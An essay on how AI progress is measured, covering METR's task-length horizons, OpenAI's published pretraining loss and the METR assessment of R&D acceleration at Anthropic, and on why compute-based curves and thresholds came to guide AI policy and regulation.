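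Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. This omits the success rate and the human timings, and it treats a measure of task length as a measure of quality. Newsroom America included the human timings and distinguished checkable tasks from those that require judgement, but it said the original plot showed a doubling time of four months, when the plot showed seven.

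The International AI Safety Report 2026, written for governments, was more careful. It said that AI agents could reliably complete some tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour. The word "programmer" limits the claim to software, and "reliably" reflects a stricter standard than a 50% success rate. The official figure is far less dramatic than the graph, although both describe the same models.

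### The slowdown of 2024 and 2025

While the task-length trend was speeding up, some people argued that AI had slowed down. News reports in late 2024 said that larger pretraining runs were bringing disappointing gains. The scaling laws describe only this phase of training.

The idea that AI progress had slowed seemed to gain support in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and many users were underwhelmed. Within days David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that predictions of a rapid take-off had been wrong, because the leading companies' models were clustering at similar levels. This was a fair point against the idea that one company would pull far ahead of the others, but it wasn't evidence that the whole group had slowed.

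ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, compared the launch with METR's data instead. He had thought that horizons might reach 8 hours by then, and GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. But the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Progress had fallen short of the most aggressive forecasts and was still somewhat faster than before. METR's revision later raised GPT-5's horizon to more than three and a half hours, which nobody could have known in the week of the launch.

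### OpenAI's record of loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist partly settled the argument by publishing the loss of OpenAI's models after pretraining, which he called by its other name, log-perplexity (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The test text was OpenAI's own code. According to *GPT 4.5*, staff had long favoured this code because they knew it was not on the internet, so a model could not have memorised it.

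overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column of the table converts them into the average chance that a model gave to the right next token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss | Chance given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
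| Range where OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The reports of a slowdown were therefore right about pretraining, at least at OpenAI. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later training and from models that reason at length before answering. People who concluded that AI as a whole had stalled were generalizing from pretraining, the only part of the process that had, and they were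 also wrong to expect that stall to last. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the new figures as rare confirmation from a closed company that pretraining could still improve.

The loss curve got steeper at the break, whereas the scaling laws predict that it flattens over time if compute grows steadily. More compute alone can hardly explain this. If OpenAI's pretraining compute had been growing fivefold a year and loss had kept responding to it in the same way, compute would have had to grow roughly 90,000-fold a year for loss to fall 7.1 times faster.

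In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the line was unusually flat before 2026 and then steepened as OpenAI caught up, first with saved-up research and then with chips it had not been able to use well. The explanation fits the timing, though gw doesn't claim to have proved it.

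The forecast depends heavily on which explanation is right. At the new rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 in five or six months, compared with about three years at the old rate. If gw is right, the steep line will bend again when the backlog runs out. Only a few models lie on that line, which makes it hard to judge. The measurement may also be at fault. The test set is small, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Toby Ord suspected that the graph's shape was an artefact.

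Broader measures of ability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reported that METR offered a hypothesis on 5 December to explain the difference. Loss measures how well a model predicts each token, whereas benchmark scores also depend on how well it uses a long series of tokens to work something out, and models differ in that skill. Whatever the reason, "seven times faster" is not a measure of what the models can do.

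### Anthropic's threshold

METR also looked for acceleration inside Anthropic, where it could see unpublished data. Its central estimate, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the confidence interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing research on AI.

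Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. dprkay (2026) redrew the published graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a single jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, matched the data quite well. Growth still accelerates in this fit, but part of the gain comes from a jump that would not repeat every year.

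Commentators soon extrapolated the new rate. Cotra (2026) wrote in the subtitle of *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year" if the acceleration compounds. The conclusion depends mostly on that condition. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considered the assessment strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then feed on itself. A doubled pace ruled out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would block any speed-up, but such a shortage might still block one later.

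Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. In the first version of the filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

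This is a rare case of an extrapolation triggering a company's own safety rule. Basing the rule on a forecast makes sense because a company that waits for proof of very fast progress will have less time to respond. The weakness is that Anthropic makes the forecast, holds most of the evidence and decides when the condition applies. Outsiders cannot tell whether its caution about current models reflects disagreement with METR's central estimate or a lawyer's preference for safer wording in a document that investors can sue over.

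### Choosing what to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down together, in an essay on pacing the frontier. Pachocki linked to the essay when he published OpenAI's figures, and proposed loss as a measure that developers could compare and use as a basis for shared safety standards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped that companies would agree on common limits, and connected the idea to the White House Accords, in which companies had promised to develop safety standards. Such an agreement requires a number that every company calculates in the same way, but not a date for the arrival of dangerous AI.

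Loss has one clear advantage over training compute for this purpose, because it falls when a developer finds better methods as well as when it buys more chips. But the measured loss depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens, so two companies' figures are hard to compare. It also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. A limit set at GPT-4's loss in 2023 would hardly have constrained OpenAI before 2026, and over that period the time horizon of its models rose from under 4 minutes to more than 200 minutes. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, Anthropic preferred tests of capability but had not named one by the end of November.

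## Why curves carried weight with policymakers

To slow down together, AI companies need a number they can all calculate. Lawmakers in Washington, Brussels, Sacramento and Albany had already looked for such a number, and all chose training compute. Scholars have offered several explanations for why officials gave weight to compute and the curves based on it: compute is easy to measure, officials under attack like to have a number to point to, forecasts of growth helped cause the growth, and governments took advice from the people who drew the curves. These could all be true, but the evidence for some is much better than for others.

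### What officials can count

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for regulating AI through compute. It rates compute, the other inputs to AI and the finished model on four properties that matter to a regulator.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
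| Excludable (owners can keep others out) | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute scores well because chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in 2023 were as large as the kind used to train GPT-4. Two people cannot use the same processing time, whereas anyone who downloads an algorithm can copy it for almost nothing. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. The ratings are the team's own judgement, though, and they admit that their focus on deep learning, which uses a lot of compute, made compute more likely to look important.

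Measurability explains well why lawmakers chose compute as the unit for their thresholds. METR's time horizon has probably persuaded more of the public than any compute curve, but METR can calculate it only once a model exists, and none of these lawmakers built a threshold on it. Once the US government could run classified tests, it relied on them instead of compute in Executive Order 14409. But measurability cannot explain why officials thought advanced AI needed watching in the first place, because a quantity can be easy to measure, like a company's number of employees, without giving officials a reason for concern.

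In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that the convenience of compute as a measure of danger did damage. They write that because officials never properly defined the harm they wanted to prevent, "the proxy of compute steadily became the objective." The mirage is the belief that the danger of a large language model (LLM) grows in proportion to the compute used to train it.

Their best evidence against compute thresholds is military. Ukraine's forces use models with only millions of parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on hardware about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200 chip. Someone in China has assembled a dataset for training a model to find the radar and missile components on American and allied warships. No compute threshold would cover systems like these. Sastry and colleagues had conceded two years earlier that specialised military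 AI probably needs other policies.

Gupta and Reddie also blame the missing definition for the instability of American policy. They point out that the Commerce Department dropped the diffusion rule without discussing weapons. This part of their argument is less convincing, because Biden's 2023 order did name the harms and Trump still revoked it. A new administration with different priorities is a simpler explanation for both reversals. A precise definition would have made the reversals easier to criticise but would hardly have prevented them.

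Gupta and Reddie propose testing what systems of any size can do, such as whether they can design a new toxic molecule or write a working cyberattack, and setting thresholds from the results. If cheaper chips turned out to be enough for a dangerous task, the Commerce Department would have to change its limits at once. They say that compute is not irrelevant, and they differ from Sastry and colleagues mainly over whether tests or compute should come first, though a regulator who wants early warning will need both.

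### Numbers as a defence

The historian Theodore Porter (1996) argues in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* that officials and professions adopt strict numerical rules when they are weak, because outsiders don't trust their judgement. His explanation differs from the usual view of quantification as a sign of expert power.

His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. From 1936 the law allowed it to build a flood-control project only if the benefits exceeded the costs. Electricity companies and railways, which stood to lose business, sent people to congressional hearings to attack the Corps's figures. A rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, wanted to build the same dam in California, but it counted benefits differently and got a contradictory answer. The two agencies fought over the dam for more than a decade. Uniform methods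 came to look like the only way to avoid another such fight, and adopting them meant each agency gave up some discretion.

If Porter is right, agencies that face constant challenge should prefer published numbers, while those protected from challenge should rely on judgement. AI policy fits this fairly well. The European Commission, which answers to 27 governments and many companies, uses a published threshold. The director of the National Security Agency, who faces much less outside scrutiny, decides from classified evidence. But two cases are a small sample, and companies also have reason to want a published number because they can plan around it.

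Porter also describes how tax accountants look for loopholes, the authorities write more rules to close them, and the accountants then look for loopholes in the new rules. Nvidia's redesigned chips for China, and the stricter American limits that followed, fit this pattern closely.

Unlike the Corps, which critics forced to explain its sampling methods and its assumptions about interest rates, the people who chose the 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ thresholds have never published a derivation. Once set, a threshold stops officials from favouring one company over another. But choosing it still took judgement, and expressing it as a round power of ten makes that judgement hard to see.

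Jerome Ravetz made a harsher point in "In Numbers We Trust," his 1997 review of Porter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*. He wrote that the results of a calculation become meaningless when analysts hide the uncertainty in its inputs. This criticism applies better to a forecast that gives a year for the arrival of a dangerous ability but no range. It is too severe for a FLOP count, which is a real quantity even if it relates only loosely to danger.

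### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

Sociologists who study expectations argue that forecasts influence the future as well as describe it, with Moore's law as the standard example. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, write that promises give new technologies much of their momentum, especially when investors must keep paying before anyone has shown that a product is useful.

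Different firms supply the tools and materials for each of the many steps in making chips, so they have to plan together years ahead. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, Moore's Law gave them a common target. The historian David Brock compares it to a law passed by Congress, while the writer Kevin Kelly thinks the materials themselves set the pace and people can do little to change it. Gordon Moore took Brock's side. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes him calling the trend "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

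Mollick (2006) found that Moore's law had also looked more accurate than it was. In 1965 Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. His 1975 graph had no chips from 1965 to 1968, because none came close to what was technically possible. Robert Noyce, Moore's co-founder at Intel, reprinted the graph for a wider audience without that explanation, so growth seemed unbroken.

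Memory chips later improved steadily, with density doubling about every 26 months. Mollick attributes much of this to competition. Japanese firms released one generation of memory chips almost two years before most American firms, which had lost time trying techniques meant for the following generation. A firm that fell behind the curve lost the market, and trying to get too far ahead could have the same result.

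Something similar may have happened in AI, depending on the curve. Growth in training compute reflects what companies chose to spend, so expectations can certainly sustain it. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year and the compute that a dollar buys doubles every two years, spending on the largest training runs has to grow about 3.5-fold a year, which companies would not keep up without expecting a large return.

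There is good evidence that scaling research contributed to this expectation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the consistency of the scaling laws led many developers and investors to use them to guide major investments. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the laws as "a managerial rationale for continued investment". *AI's Scale* (2026), by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, cites one bank's estimate that the world will spend $2.9 trillion on data centres between 2025 and 2028.

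But the belief in scaling is older than the published curve. MacKenzie quotes Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI's founders had an almost religious belief that neural networks would keep improving with scale. They started the company in 2015, and its researchers published their scaling laws in 2020. Compute had also been growing about fourfold a year since 2010, so the scaling laws can't have started that growth, though they may have sustained the funding for it.

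The relation between compute and loss is much harder to explain as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Investors can pay for more compute, but they can't decide how much it will lower the loss. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had also found power laws before OpenAI did, as Gupta and Reddie note.

One way to tell whether a curve holds because people believe in it or because it reflects a real regularity is to look for curves that people believed in and paid for, but that broke anyway. OpenAI's 2018 compute trend was famous, but it broke because nobody could afford to continue it. Pretraining loss at OpenAI hardly improved for about three years while the industry spent more and more. Belief and money were evidently not enough to sustain either trend. If funding collapsed instead, compute should grow more slowly, but a model trained with a given amount of compute should be no worse than before.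 Funding has not collapsed since 2020, so nobody has been able to test this.

Task scores fall somewhere in between, because developers can train their models for the tests. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023) applies Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people target it. METR's time horizons face this risk now that companies compete over them, though the trend began before METR published its graph.

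Expectations can also fail while a scaling law holds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted. Lower loss does not guarantee customers, and *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) warns that if returns disappoint, companies will be left with debts and with infrastructure they built for profits that never came. The compute trend could end that way even if the relation between compute and loss still holds.

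### Who drew the curves

Some of the people who measured the curves also built the models and advised governments on what to do about them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* had 19 authors, five of whom, including the lead author, worked at OpenAI. The US National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, drew on OpenAI's compute research in its 2021 report.

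The law professor Claire Boine (2026), in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, argues that belief in scaling affected the EU's AI Act. The Commission had designed the law around biased algorithms, such as a fraud detection system that wrongly accused thousands of Dutch families. Then ChatGPT appeared, and negotiators needed rules for general-purpose models quickly. AI safety researchers had followed such models most closely, and most of them shared the leading companies' belief in scaling. According to Boine, negotiators consulted these researchers, who suggested a FLOP threshold, and the European Parliament accepted their reasoning.

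It is plausible that safety researchers proposed the threshold, and this would explain why it seems out of place in a law about how people use AI, but Boine cites no document or interview to support the claim. Her argument about what the threshold misses is stronger. Companion chatbots, which imitate friendship or romance, can seriously harm vulnerable teenagers, and their developers often use fairly small models.

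Critics also doubt the forecasts themselves. In *AI Scaling Myths*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that people had misunderstood what scaling research shows. They also argued that developers were already running short of good training data and that the market was pushing them towards smaller models. They saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. If they are right about the research, a government that extends the curves to human-level AI is relying on a prediction the research never made.

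The essay was right that a lower loss doesn't imply any particular ability, and its doubts about pretraining seemed justified for more than a year. But its claim was only about pretraining alone. Much of the progress after 2024 came from reinforcement learning and from models that reason at length, so that progress hardly counts against the claim. A legislator who took the essay to mean that progress was about to slow down would still have been badly wrong.

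The defense of the insiders is that they had the data. OpenAI knew for years how its models' loss was changing, but the public found out only in November 2026. Several insiders' forecasts of fast progress also came true, including Amodei's growth rates and Aschenbrenner's predictions for 2025 and 2026. In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at AI companies, expected scale to drive a significant fraction of progress in the coming years. Epoch AI now attributes most of that progress to scale. Forecasters outside the companies more often underestimated progress.

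This record deserves weight, but people can easily overrate it because they remember the forecasts that succeeded. OpenAI's researchers also published a compute trend that soon broke, and they gave developers bad advice about model size. Inside knowledge helps most with the near future. Moore told Mollick that he knew about new products a year or two before most people, and the last point on his 1965 graph was a chip that his company had not yet released. In 1975 he based his forecast partly on another unreleased product, a type of memory chip, which then failed. An AI executive who forecasts next year's models may likewise be describing something that already exists in the laboratory, but has much less of an advantage when forecasting ten years ahead.

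Self-interest explains less than critics sometimes suggest. Boine herself rejects the idea that OpenAI only pretended to pursue human-level AI to raise money. California and New York put the heaviest duties on large companies, whereas rules that AI companies had used the curves to write against their smaller rivals should fall hardest on those rivals. Nvidia profits more than almost anyone from the belief that compute decides everything, yet its chief executive attacked the export controls that rest on that belief. The companies' influence is easier to see in who had the evidence and whom officials asked for advice. Gupta and Reddie propose that a federal standards body test models on secure public computers, so that the government would not have to rely on the companies' own account.

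### When to act on an uncertain curve

Officials still have to decide what to do with a forecast that might be right. Boine describes this difficulty using the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology in 1980. While a technology is new, nobody can foresee its effects well enough to regulate it properly. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on it that changing course is slow and expensive.

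How sure an official needs to be depends on the measure. In the simplest version, a precaution is worth taking if

p × r × L > C

A precaution is worth taking if the expected harm it prevents is greater than its cost. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the harm would cost $100 billion. A reporting rule that costs $10 million and prevents 1% of the harm is worth having if the probability of the harm happening when nobody acts is above 1%. A moratorium that costs $20 billion and prevents half of the harm is worth having only if that probability is above 40%. The same shaky forecast can therefore justify a reporting rule but not a moratorium.

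An obvious weakness of the formula is that nobody has a reliable value for p. If L is large enough, as in arguments about human extinction, even a tiny p would justify almost anything. Anyone who argues this way should still give the public some evidence that p isn't practically zero, and a scaling curve doesn't provide that evidence.

An official can also wait for better evidence, which makes sense if it will arrive early enough to use. But legislation is slow, and the EU took five years to go from proposing the AI Act to being able to fine the developers of the largest models. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, it grows 25-fold in two years. A legislature that waits for clear proof of danger may therefore pass a law designed for models much weaker than those in use when it takes effect. If progress is slow, waiting does little harm and will probably lead to a better law.

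Policy mistakes are also easier to accept if somebody can undo them. Trump ended Biden's reporting rule by signing an order. The effects of chip controls are harder to reverse, because the controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and lifting them would not close the new factories. Doing nothing can also have irreversible effects, since a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

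A rule based on a forecast should change when the forecast proves wrong. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments review controlled technologies periodically, leave small-scale computing alone and use compute controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance. Gupta and Reddie want test results to trigger changes, though they admit companies could learn to game the tests. Either approach needs somebody with the authority and staff to change the rule. The European Commission has the authority to change its threshold but has not done so.
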